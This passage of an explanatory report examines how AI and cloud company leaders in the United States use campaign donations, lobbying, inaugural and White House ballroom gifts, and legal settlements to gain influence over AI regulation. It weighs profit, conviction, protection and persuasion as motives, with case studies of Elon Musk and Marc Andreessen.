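# AI Company Leaders, Political Money and the Lobbying over AI Regulation

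## How money and access reach governments, and why companies use them

The companies that build large AI models, rent out the computing power those models run on, or make the chips depend heavily on governments. Officials decide what safety duties the firms have, where they may put data centres, which countries may buy their chips and who wins public contracts. Since 2024, many of the firms' leaders and main investors have also become political donors and advisers, above all in the United States. Political alignment here means a leader's visible support for a party, politician or government, not the technical problem of making AI systems behave as intended. People dispute whether an AI company's lobbying changes, and whether it succeeds more often, when the company's leader supports a government.

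### Where the money goes

Most of the money that AI companies and their leaders put into politics goes to people who hold or seek office, groups that campaign for them, a president's inauguration or building projects, or think tanks that supply officials with ideas. It seldom enters a government budget. Companies may also make commercial deals with a government, such as selling an AI service to public agencies at a token price or handing over a share of sales in return for permission to make them. US law treats each route differently, which largely explains why the big sums go where they do.

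Direct gifts to candidates are the smallest kind of political contribution. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal elections, lists the 2025 and 2026 caps in *Contribution limits*. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 over a race, because the primary and the general election count separately. A party's national committee may accept up to $443,000 a year from one person, made up of $44,300 for its main account and $132,900 for each of three special accounts (convention, headquarters and legal costs). Companies may not give to candidates, parties or ordinary political action committees (PACs), according to *2025-2026 Federal Contribution Limits* by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. Anyone who gives a committee more than $200 appears in public records with their employer and occupation, according to the reference site PolicyRisk.

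Companies may spend as much as they like on their own election messages because of *Citizens United v. FEC*. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to pay cable companies to offer a film about Hillary Clinton shortly before the 2008 primaries, when federal law forbade corporations to fund such broadcasts. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in January 2010. According to the FEC's (2010) summary, the majority held that spending independent of a candidate does not cause corruption or the appearance of it. The Court kept the disclosure rules and left the ban on company gifts to candidates in place. Two months later, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to gifts to groups that only spend independently, which led to super PACs.

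A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, and must name its donors. It may not give money to candidates, according to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Donald Trump. That is about 1,800 times the $14,000 the couple could have given any one candidate over a primary and a general election.

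Whether the caps apply then depends on whether the spending is independent. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* describes a three-part test, and an advertisement that meets all three parts counts as a gift to the candidate, subject to the caps. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for it. Its content must concern the election, for instance by naming a House candidate in that candidate's district within 90 days of the vote. The campaign must also have been involved, by asking for the advertisement, joining in decisions about its content or timing, or passing on its own plans in a substantial discussion. No agreement is needed. Material from a public source, including a candidate's own website, does not normally count as inside information, though, so a campaign can publish the points it wants voters to hear and a super PAC can use them.

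The Supreme Court loosened campaign finance rules again on 30 June 2026, allowing parties to spend without limit in open cooperation with their candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the caps on individual contributions remain and companies can still fund outside groups. The Court accepts only one reason for restricting campaign money, preventing the exchange of a gift for an official act, and rejects "undue influence" as a reason. Critics of the AI industry mostly complain about goodwill and access, which US campaign law cannot restrict on that reading.

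Donors who prefer not to appear in public records can give to a nonprofit that does not disclose its funders, usually a group under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such a group may accept any amount from anyone, including companies, and campaign on issues, as long as elections are not its main activity. Critics call this "dark money". The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works for tighter campaign finance rules, traces the growth of dark money to the 2010 ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC*. A 501(c)(4) group can also give to a super PAC, which then lists the group as the donor in its public reports, not the people who funded the group.

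Inaugural committees are the private bodies that pay for a president's parade and balls. The FEC's *Funding inaugural committee activities* lists no cap on donations to them, and companies may give but foreign nationals may not. Within 90 days of the ceremony, the committee must report the name and address of every donor of $200 or more, with the date and amount of the gift, under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *36 USC 510*. A company that employs lobbyists must also list the gift in its half-yearly lobbying report, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contributing to Inaugurals, Transitions, or Candidate Debt Retirement*. The timing of inaugural gifts bears on motive, because they come after the vote, when they cannot help anyone win and the donor already knows who will hold power.

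Campaign finance law's caps and reporting deadlines do not apply to presidential building projects. Technology executives have given millions towards Trump's reconstruction of the White House's East Wing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Most think tanks are charities, which may accept donations of any size but may not back candidates, and they largely decide for themselves whether to name their donors. Discounts and revenue shares become public, if at all, through contracts, company accounts or announcements.

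Access, the chance to make a case to an official in person, leaves the fewest records. Trump gave a White House dinner for executives of OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft and Meta in September 2025, and has since appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen to a White House advisory council, neither of which requires a filing.

### How much the firms spend on registered lobbying

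Registered lobbying is the best-documented channel. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbying firms and companies to report who lobbied, for whom, on what subjects and at what cost, but it does not limit how much they spend. Total federal lobbying spending was $5.33 billion in 2025, up 16 percent from the year before, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*.

It is harder to determine how much of that spending concerned AI, because nobody has to report it by topic. Mike Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady of the campaign group Public Citizen searched the filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. Their report, *Generative Influence* (2026), counted 3,570 lobbyists who reported such work at least once in 2025. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Their clients rose from 304 to 1,024 over the same period, and companies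 or their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hirings. Because one mention in one quarter is enough to be counted, the figures show how widely the subject has spread but give little indication of how much effort went into lobbying on it. The count also misses lobbyists who worked on data centres but reported the work as "energy infrastructure".

Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms took in almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, less than 5 percent of the $2.81 billion that all clients paid such firms. The AI figure overcounts because it includes whole invoices on which AI was one item of several, and because its search terms include "smart glasses" and "internet of things". It also undercounts because it leaves out companies' own lobbying staff and any adviser who does not register. The defence company TurbineOne, for example, uses a large Washington lobbying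 firm for its AI messaging, but the firm has not registered to lobby for it, so the figure excludes those fees.

The totals for individual companies are firmer, but they cover lobbying on all subjects. In the table below, the 2025 sums for Meta and OpenAI are from the campaign group Issue One, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The other 2025 sums are from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, on the education site DeepLearning.AI. The 2026 figures are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and the lobbyist counts are from Tanglis and O'Grady.

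| Company | All federal lobbying, 2025 ($ million) | April–June 2026 ($ million) | Lobbyists reporting AI work, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | nearly 6 | 55 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | – | 48 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 | 5.3 | 45 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | about 3 | 63 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 | 28 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 | 1.2 | 28 or fewer |
| Anthropic | – | 1.97 | 28 or fewer |

Meta's $26 million lobbying total covers more than AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists digital taxes, trade, privacy, copyright, content moderation and European rules among the other subjects on which the largest firms lobby. OpenAI and Anthropic's whole business is AI, so their totals are much closer to what they spend on lobbying about it. Those totals are small but rising fast. Four years ago, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists.

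*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta still led in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the same quarter, 22 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. Double counting may explain the gap, because a company's own total is meant to include what it paid outside firms, so adding those firms' reports inflates the sum. Spending clearly grew, but its exact level is uncertain.

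Election money now exceeds lobbying fees. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that by late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors for the 2026 midterms. It describes them as copying the crypto industry, known for its super PAC Fairshake.

### Four explanations

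Critics fear that this money and access will lead to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In the best-known version of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and have it designed for their benefit. Capture can therefore involve stricter rules, such as a licensing scheme that only the largest firms can afford. A company's request for stricter rules has to be judged the same way as a request for none, by whether the result would serve the public or the industry.

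Critics say the companies spend for profit. The Campaign Legal Center says a very small group stands to earn astronomical sums from AI just as officials are deciding how to regulate it, and spends to install the officials and policies it prefers. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) says the companies have already benefited, because the Trump administration has dropped or settled major investigations into them and backs their push for federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. But not all the money serves the same policy goals, and POGO concedes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Holders of the profit view can answer that a rule may also be worth money to a company if its rivals find it harder to obey.

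Donors tend to say they give out of conviction. They would say that rich people have political beliefs like anyone else, and that a gift that angers customers, staff and the other party is a poor investment. Those beliefs may well be about AI itself, and people with no financial stake in the industry can hold them too. The policy researcher Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to advanced AI, and proposes that private bodies certify developers under government supervision. An executive who agrees, and who gives to politicians who agree, is doing what campaign donors have always done. But the executive's beliefs and financial interests favor the same policy, so we cannot tell from the gift alone which of them motivated it.

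In the protection explanation, the pressure comes from politicians instead of companies. Officials award contracts, license exports, approve mergers and open investigations, and a politician who has threatened a company hardly needs to ask it for money. The gift is then like an insurance premium, and the company would prefer that nobody paid. The Campaign Legal Center argues for the profit view but provides some of the best support for this one. It writes that Trump abandoned the custom of limiting inaugural gifts and has governed in his second term in an "explicitly transactional" way.

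Lobbyists describe their work as persuasion. Officials have to write rules for a technology few of them know well, and companies employ people who do. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman describes the job as explaining Silicon Valley and Washington to each other, and several colleagues owe their standing to earlier work in Congress on technology law. On this account, the money pays for staff and does not buy votes. Michael Beckel of Issue One is more critical, telling Fortune (2026) that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives". If money decides whose arguments officials hear, it is hard to separate persuasion from buying influence.

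The explanations do make different predictions:

| | Timing of gifts | Recipients | The firm's own position | Firms that do not give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit** | Shortly before decisions that affect earnings | Whoever has the power to decide, in either party | Shifts when a different rule becomes more profitable | Do worse when officials decide firm by firm |
| **Conviction** | Steady, even while the party is out of power | People who share the donor's views, likely losers included | Holds even where it costs the firm money | Do no worse, unless the policy itself hurts them |
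| **Protection** | After a threat, or after a hostile politician wins | The person who made the threat, or a project close to them | Criticism stops; requests stay modest | Face investigations, lost contracts or bans |
| **Persuasion** | Unrelated to decisions; lobbying peaks while officials draft rules | Few gifts; expertise goes to whoever writes the rules | Holds, while officials move towards the better case | Do as well, if they argue as well |

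Profit and protection are the two motives hardest to tell apart, because both predict gifts to whoever has just won. They differ in whether a threat came before the gift, and in whether the company wanted something new or only to be left alone. The last column helps only when officials treat firms individually, as with contracts, export licences and investigations, because a law that spares a whole industry also spares the firms that gave nothing.

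A favourable decision that follows a political gift is weak evidence that the gift influenced it. In an invented example, a cloud company called Halden gives $5 million to a new president's inaugural committee in January. In April the government cancels a rule on data centres' power use, which saves Halden $200 million. But the president had promised to cancel the rule during the campaign, before Halden gave anything, and eight of Halden's ten competitors gave nothing and gained just as much. Halden's managers may have given because they already expected a friendly president. The evidence that the gift influenced the decision would be much stronger if the government had kept the rule and exempted only Halden, over the objections of its own engineers.

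Even if the rule had survived, the $5 million might have had an effect, because the president might have tightened the rule without the money. The effect can only be judged by comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so studies that try to measure the effect of political money look for firms or officials that are alike in everything but the gift.

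## Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen: backing Trump in 2024

Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump within three days of each other in July 2024. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the AI company xAI. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm (one that buys stakes in young companies) with large holdings in AI and cryptocurrency. All three men publicly explained their choices before the election, so their stated reasons can be compared with what their companies stood to gain and what happened after Trump won.

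### What technology founders thought before

Few people in the technology industry backed Trump in 2016. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) reports a February 2017 survey of founders and chief executives chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of people in the industry. Of the 4,245 approached, 691 (16 percent) replied, including 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents and were excluded. Of the rest, 75 percent had supported Hillary Clinton and 9 percent had supported Trump.

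The founders were liberal on most subjects. Ninety-six percent supported same-sex marriage, 83 percent supported higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year, and 82 percent wanted universal healthcare even if taxes had to rise. But on the regulation of business they answered much like Republican donors. Eighty-two percent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors. When given four combinations of policies, 60 percent of founders chose the one in which the government taxes the wealthy for social programmes but does not regulate business tightly. They were the only group in the study in which a majority chose that combination.

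To test whether founders oppose regulation because it costs them money, the researchers asked half the sample whether it was fair for the taxi app Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. About 93 percent of founders approved of Uber's pricing and 96 percent of the florists', although they had no stake in the flower business. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the general public thought the florists' pricing was unfair. In another test, mentioning the technology industry in a question about whether regulation does more harm than good made founders a little more hostile to regulation, but it affected Democratic donors at least as much.

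Broockman and colleagues do not rule out self-interest, and respondents gave up nothing by holding an opinion about florists. The typical respondent ran a company with up to about 100 employees, so the survey provides little direct evidence about billionaires. Still, it favours the conviction explanation, because respondents already disliked regulation in 2017, when most of them voted for Democrats. A founder could switch from Clinton to Trump without changing any opinion if regulation came to matter more to them than other issues.

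### Andreessen and Horowitz

Andreessen and Horowitz describe their own move in roughly that way. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced that their firm would enter politics for the first time, as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who judged candidates on technology. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the main threat to startups and promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of their party or their positions on other issues. Eleven days later, they named Trump as their choice in a podcast the firm published as *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024).

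They gave three main reasons, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen's "final straw" was a Biden administration proposal to tax people worth more than $100 million at 25 percent a year on unrealised capital gains, the rise in value of assets they have not sold. Andreessen argued that founders' wealth is mostly in shares that are hard to sell, so they would have to keep giving up parts of their companies to pay the tax in cash, and venture capital would end. The second reason was Biden's executive order on AI, which Andreessen said would create a cartel of large companies. The third was crypto regulation. They accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, of going outside the law to crush an industry they had invested in heavily.

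Some of this was overstated. Biden's order required developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests, but they did not need a licence to build a model. The tax was a budget proposal that Congress never passed. Fortune also noted that the two men left out the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX and venture firms' role in the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, both of which gave regulators reason to look harder.

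Andreessen and Horowitz gave much less than Musk. Andreessen gave more than $5 million to groups backing Trump, and Horowitz gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump*. Claypool's *Robo-Trump*, also from Public Citizen, uses a wider count that includes gifts pledged in 2025 and puts Andreessen at $93.6 million and Horowitz and his wife Felicia at $44.1 million. Their firm later gave to Leading the Future, a super PAC for the AI industry, as part of the same one-issue approach.

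Horowitz then gave $2.5 million to a super PAC backing Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. He told staff in an October 2024 memo that Harris was an old friend of his and his wife's (Carson and McBride, 2024, *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support*). He wrote that the firm's position had not changed, because Harris had not yet said what her technology policy would be, and he called the Biden administration's record on technology destructive.

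The profit explanation predicts that a donor would give the same amount to each side a few weeks before a close election. Friendship would also explain the equal gifts, and Andreessen made no matching gift. But the Harris gift shows that at least one of the two partners did not think he had to do everything possible to secure a Trump victory.

Conviction and profit are hard to separate here because all three complaints concerned the firm's income. *The Little Tech Agenda* is more revealing where it accuses the largest technology companies of using government to strangle startups, but also objects that regulators are stopping those companies from buying startups. Someone mainly concerned about the power of large companies would probably welcome that intervention, but a venture capital firm would not, because it makes much of its money when large companies buy the startups it has invested in.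 A critic writing in Tech Policy Press reads the whole agenda as a defence of the firm's portfolio against consumer protection. That seems too strong, since the firm had set out its view of AI regulation seven months before it endorsed anyone and has held to it since. Fewer founders agreed with Andreessen about the tax, though, at least if the 2017 answers about taxing the rich still held.

After the election Andreessen spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, advising the president-elect and his circle, according to an interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day in office. This was a win for Andreessen Horowitz, but every AI developer gained from it, including those that had given to Harris. The two partners' money may have helped elect Trump, but it does not seem to have changed his mind about the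 order, since he had already promised to cancel it before they endorsed him.

### Musk's money and his post in government

Musk spent about $290 million on Trump and other Republicans in 2024. He also campaigned on stage and hosted a live conversation with Trump on his social network X. A rival political committee complained to the FEC that the conversation was an illegal corporate gift.

At rallies, Musk gave free speech and immigration as reasons for backing Trump. He had also complained about regulators for years. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses rocket launches, proposed fines against SpaceX in September 2024, Musk wrote that humanity would stay confined to Earth without radical reform of the agency. He has wanted to settle Mars for over twenty years, so he may well have been sincere, though faster launch licences would also earn SpaceX a great deal of money.

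Musk's companies had more business with the government than almost any other donor's. According to *Calculating Risk* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, they had received more than $38 billion in federal contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits over more than twenty years, and held current contracts worth more than $10 billion. When Trump took office on 20 January 2025, they also faced at least 65 actual or potential actions by 11 federal agencies, including car safety inquiries and a lawsuit over racial harassment.

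On the same day, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and put Musk in charge. Despite its name, DOGE was a White House unit for cutting staff, contracts and agencies. Musk was a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve at most 130 days in a year. Federal criminal law bars such officials, like permanent ones, from taking a personal and substantial part in matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they obtain a waiver. The Senate staff found no sign that Musk had sold assets, stepped aside from any matter, filed a financial disclosure or received a waiver. The White House told a court that Musk only advised the president and could not make decisions. It also said that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left him to judge whether he had one.

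DOGE then went into agencies that regulated Musk's companies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had authority over Tesla's car loans and a payment service that X was planning. In November 2024, Musk had called for the bureau to be abolished. In February 2025, hours after reportedly gaining access to its headquarters and computers, he posted "CFPB RIP" with a gravestone. DOGE also oversaw layoffs at the SEC, which had sued Musk six days before the inauguration, alleging that he had not properly disclosed his purchase of Twitter shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office argued in a report on his time in government that some of his actions may have broken conflict-of-interest and bribery laws, and that others were scandalous whether or not they were crimes.

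Musk had a clear conflict of interest, but that does not show why he took the job. DOGE also cut medical research grants and other spending unrelated to his companies, and the work hurt Tesla. Its deliveries fell 13 percent in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, amid protests against Musk at its showrooms. If he had wanted only profit, he could have had access to the administration without taking such a public role, which included waving a chainsaw on stage.

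### The cases against his companies

The best-known figure for what Musk stood to gain is $2.37 billion, the Senate staff's estimate of his companies' legal exposure. Staff listed every federal investigation, lawsuit and complaint they could find in public sources that was open, or that nobody had confirmed as closed, around January 2025. They worked out which law each might involve and calculated the largest penalty that law allowed. They managed this for 40 of the 65 matters. Four examples show how much the result depends on the assumptions:

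| Matter | Staff's maximum | How they reached it | Position in late April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's claims about its self-driving features (Justice Department criminal inquiry) | $1.19 billion | Twice Tesla's 2024 revenue from the software | No public outcome |
| Racial harassment at a Tesla factory (lawsuit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission) | $462 million | $300,000 for each of 1,540 Black employees | In court |
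| SpaceX's alleged refusal to hire refugees and people granted asylum (Justice Department) | $46.1 million | $4,610 for each of 10,000 people hired | Dropped in February 2025 |
| SpaceX's breaches of launch rules (FAA) | $633,009 | Fines the agency had already proposed | No update |

The self-driving inquiry accounts for half of the total. To reach that sum, a court would have to convict Tesla in a case where prosecutors had charged nobody, and find that every dollar of the software's 2024 revenue came from false claims. In the hiring case, staff counted the people SpaceX hired, although the law sets a penalty for each person the company discriminated against. The staff say they did not try to predict outcomes. They also call the figure conservative, because it leaves out 25 matters, legal fees and the cost of changing practices. The figure is best read as a ceiling on the fines in 40 cases,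 and is a poor guide to what Musk would have paid under another president.

The Justice Department dropped the SpaceX hiring case a month after the inauguration, and the judge dismissed it with prejudice, so the government cannot bring it again. Dropping the case comes closest to a favour for one company. But a federal judge in Texas had frozen it in November 2023, after SpaceX challenged the constitutional basis of the department's in-house court, so it was already in trouble under Biden. The case also made up only 2 percent of the $2.37 billion.

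The Labor Department dropped a separate discrimination inquiry into Tesla after Trump cancelled the 1965 executive order that banned discrimination by federal contractors. It stopped every investigation under the order, which helped all the contractors involved, whether or not their owners had given Trump anything. In March the department put a lawyer who had represented SpaceX in charge of the office that had run those inquiries.

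The FAA fines are the least clear case. Musk had repeatedly called for the agency's head, Michael Whitaker, to resign, and Whitaker stepped down on inauguration day with more than three years left in his term. Three months later, the agency had published nothing further about the fines. The money is trivial for SpaceX. It may matter far more that regulators know the last head of the agency clashed with Musk and then left, and no estimate of the fines would include that effect.

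### The break and the return

Musk's favour with Trump lasted less than five months after the inauguration. In May 2025 he said he would spend less on politics because he thought he had "done enough", and he left DOGE at the end of the month. He then attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill for adding to the national debt. Trump replied that Musk was angry about losing subsidies for electric cars, and wrote on 5 June that ending Musk's government subsidies and contracts would be the easiest way to save billions. Tesla's shares fell 14 percent that day. Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, which carries NASA's astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the statement within hours.

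Musk's $290 million in political spending did not protect him once he opposed something Trump wanted. SpaceX's contracts survived, apparently because the government could not easily do without the company. No other American spacecraft was regularly carrying crews.

Musk's next gifts look more like payments for protection than anything he gave in 2024. FEC filings show that on 27 June, three weeks after the threat, he gave $5 million each to three Republican super PACs, including Trump's own, MAGA Inc. A week later he announced that he would found a new party, which doesn't fit with trying to buy peace, but nothing came of it. By the end of the year, he and Trump were appearing together again.

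Musk gave more in 2026 than in 2024. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count in which he was the largest donor of the midterm elections. No one had ever given so much in one election cycle, apart from rich candidates funding their own campaigns. Musk kept a lower profile than in 2024 while giving $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, according to Colvin's *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). That money arrived in two payments on 9 and 23 September, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's $158 million GOP donations revealed in new federal election filings* (2026). Musk attended a White House meeting on AI on 29 September, and in early October Trump gave him the National Medal of Science.

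The evidence of a reward is thin, though the order of events suggests one. The heads of Meta and Nvidia were at the same meeting, and the reconciliation came months before the September payments. In 2025, Musk lost the president's goodwill within days of a disagreement over one bill, even though he had given more than anyone. He regained it when he stopped opposing Trump and Republicans again needed money to hold Congress. This kind of favour seems to last as long as both sides need something, and past gifts add little to it.

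The size of Musk's 2026 gifts is also weaker evidence of his motives than it might seem. He was worth about $1 trillion in October 2026, so $486 million was roughly 0.05 percent of his wealth, equivalent to $100 for a household worth $200,000. He could have given that much out of sincere belief, for a small chance of a better contract, or both.

Musk also wanted different rules for AI from most of the industry. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024, a month after endorsing Trump, he supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to take safety measures. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Musk had been warning about AI for a decade, and the bill would have applied to xAI too, which weakens the cynical explanation that he took these positions because xAI was behind its rivals and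 had the most to gain from slowing them down.

On AI regulation, the Trump administration sided with Andreessen. It repealed Biden's rules and set out to override state laws of the kind Musk had supported, although Musk had given more than thirty times as much to Trump and Republicans in 2024 as Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm combined. Musk, the country's largest political donor, may never have argued for regulation from inside the White House, or he may have tried and failed to change its policy.

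## Gifts, settlements and discounts from AI and cloud companies to the Trump presidency

Musk and Andreessen backed Trump before the 2024 election. Most large technology companies gave him nothing until he had won, and several of their leaders had criticised him for years. In 2016 Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, compared Trump's campaign to Germany in the 1930s. The heads of Apple, Google and Meta publicly objected in 2017 when Trump began to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. Public Citizen notes that the same three men said nothing when he withdrew again in January 2025. They may have kept silent partly out of caution and partly because their companies now needed far more electricity for AI data centres.

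### The inauguration

Trump's inaugural committee accepted $247.7 million and refunded $6.2 million, according to the FEC's *Trump Vance Inaugural Committee, Inc*. The previous record was the $107 million he raised in 2017. About 140 people and companies gave at least $1 million each, Deccan Herald reported. Public Citizen attributes $35 million, about a seventh of the total, to the technology industry, excluding crypto companies.

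The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025) dates Altman's $1 million donation to 13 December 2024 and Amazon's to 23 December. The software company Adobe and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials each gave $1 million on 6 January 2025. Anthropic, an AI company that often supports tighter rules, gave $50,000 two days later. Altman and Apple's Tim Cook gave their own money, while Meta, Amazon and Google gave as companies and announced their donations, according to The Daily Beast. The FEC filing also lists $1 million from Nvidia, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

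The committee's first report was incomplete. NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump's Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* compared it with the lobbying reports that companies file with Congress, where Amazon and Microsoft had listed larger sums. Amazon reported giving nearly $2 million. The difference is probably the value of streaming the ceremony on its video service, which Public Citizen puts at $1 million. The committee later amended its filings.

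Donors who gave the same $1 million got different treatment at the swearing-in. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had prime seats, according to the television station KION. Altman watched from an overflow room. Fortune (2025) reported that by early January fundraisers were telling would-be donors that some events had no seats left, though a committee spokeswoman still encouraged them to give. Companies that gave after that were probably not paying for a seat.

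Technology companies had given smaller amounts to earlier inaugurations. Microsoft gave $500,000 each to Trump's first inauguration and Biden's, and Meta gave to neither. But $1 million is so little to companies of this size that even a slight chance of gaining goodwill or avoiding trouble would justify it, so their motive has to be established from other evidence.

Altman's other company, Tools for Humanity, gave more, donating $5 million to MAGA Inc. days before the inauguration. It was one of the largest corporate gifts the super PAC received between the election and the swearing-in. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife later gave $25 million. Tools for Humanity scans people's eyes to prove that they are human and issues a cryptocurrency, Worldcoin, which it had withheld from Americans because of US regulation. It launched in the United States in May 2025, after the administration had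 dropped much of the SEC's enforcement against crypto companies. But that change benefited the whole crypto industry, and Trump had promised it during the campaign.

### The White House ballroom

Companies gave far more to the ballroom that Trump is building on the site of the White House's East Wing. In October 2025 the White House named 37 donors but not the amounts they gave. A year later The Washington Post obtained the fundraisers' leaked spreadsheet, which lists 67 gifts of $10,000 or more, totaling $333 million through September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says* that donors who asked for anonymity gave $77 million of that, and that about half of the money came from federal contractors or their executives.

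The table lists these gifts alongside the companies' other payments. The ballroom amounts come from Stanciuc and from Ewall-Wice (2026), *Trump's Suck-Up Ballroom Donors Are Finally Unmasked*, and most of the others come from Public Citizen. They include pledges as well as money already paid. A dash means no payment is known.

| Giver | Inauguration | Ballroom | Other payments |
|---|---|---|---|
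| Amazon | $1 million in cash, about $1 million in services | $5 million | $40 million for a film about Melania Trump |
| Apple | $1 million, from Tim Cook | $25 million | – |
| Google | $1 million | $22 million, through a legal settlement | – |
| Meta | $1 million | $5 million | $22 million for Trump's library, through a legal settlement |
| Microsoft | $1 million | $10 million | Up to $1 million for the US venue at the 2026 Davos summit |
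| Nvidia | $1 million | $25 million | $1 million to a pro-Trump or Republican group |
| OpenAI's leaders | $1 million, from Altman | – | $5 million from Tools for Humanity and $25 million from the Brockmans to MAGA Inc. |
| Palantir (data analysis) | $1 million, from its chief executive, Alex Karp | $10 million | – |
| Anthropic | $50,000 | – | – |

The Tech Oversight Project's *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026) puts the technology industry's ballroom gifts at more than $126 million, or 38 percent of the total, the most from any industry. The group says the companies expected a return. Carpenter's *Microsoft, Nvidia Among Top White House Ballroom Donors* (2026) reports that an Nvidia spokesman told the Post the company's support for the country was "independent of any business interests" and that it was proud to give to a nonpartisan trust that serves all Americans. That trust, the Trust for the National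 Mall, is a long-established charity, and the ballroom will belong to the public. But the Tech Oversight Project notes that the money goes on to an account the president controls, and that the pledge form lists his top campaign fundraiser as the main contact.

Nvidia's behaviour also doesn't fit well with its explanation for the gift. It gave in October 2025, nearly three months after agreeing terms with Trump for selling chips in China, and asked for anonymity, the Post reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that he had contributed "in a small way", though nobody gave more. A donor who wants to look public-spirited has little reason to hide the sum. Anonymity makes more sense if the donor only needs the president to know about the gift, although a company may also hide one to avoid angering its customers and staff, whatever its reason for giving.

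The most suggestive sequence of events involves the cloud software company Salesforce. Trump praised its chief executive, Marc Benioff, at a business summit in Japan. A day later, Benioff pledged $1 million of his own money and did not want his name made public. The company then made two pledges of $1 million each, according to the Tech Oversight Project. Between those two pledges, the Army awarded Salesforce a contract worth up to $5.6 billion through 2035, for which it was the only bidder. Contracts of that size take many months to prepare, so the Army was probably working on the award before Benioff gave anything. One way to test whether the pledges influenced the award would be to find out whether the Army had planned to invite other bidders and changed its mind.

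### Two settlements and a film

Trump sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2021, arguing that they had violated his right to free speech by suspending his accounts after his supporters attacked the Capitol. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and a federal judge dismissed the Twitter case in 2022. Meta nevertheless agreed in January 2025, nine days after the inauguration, to pay $25 million, including $22 million for Trump's future presidential library. Google settled the YouTube case in September for $24.5 million, including the $22 million for the ballroom. Musk's X, formerly Twitter, paid about $10 million. Meta and Google admitted no wrongdoing.

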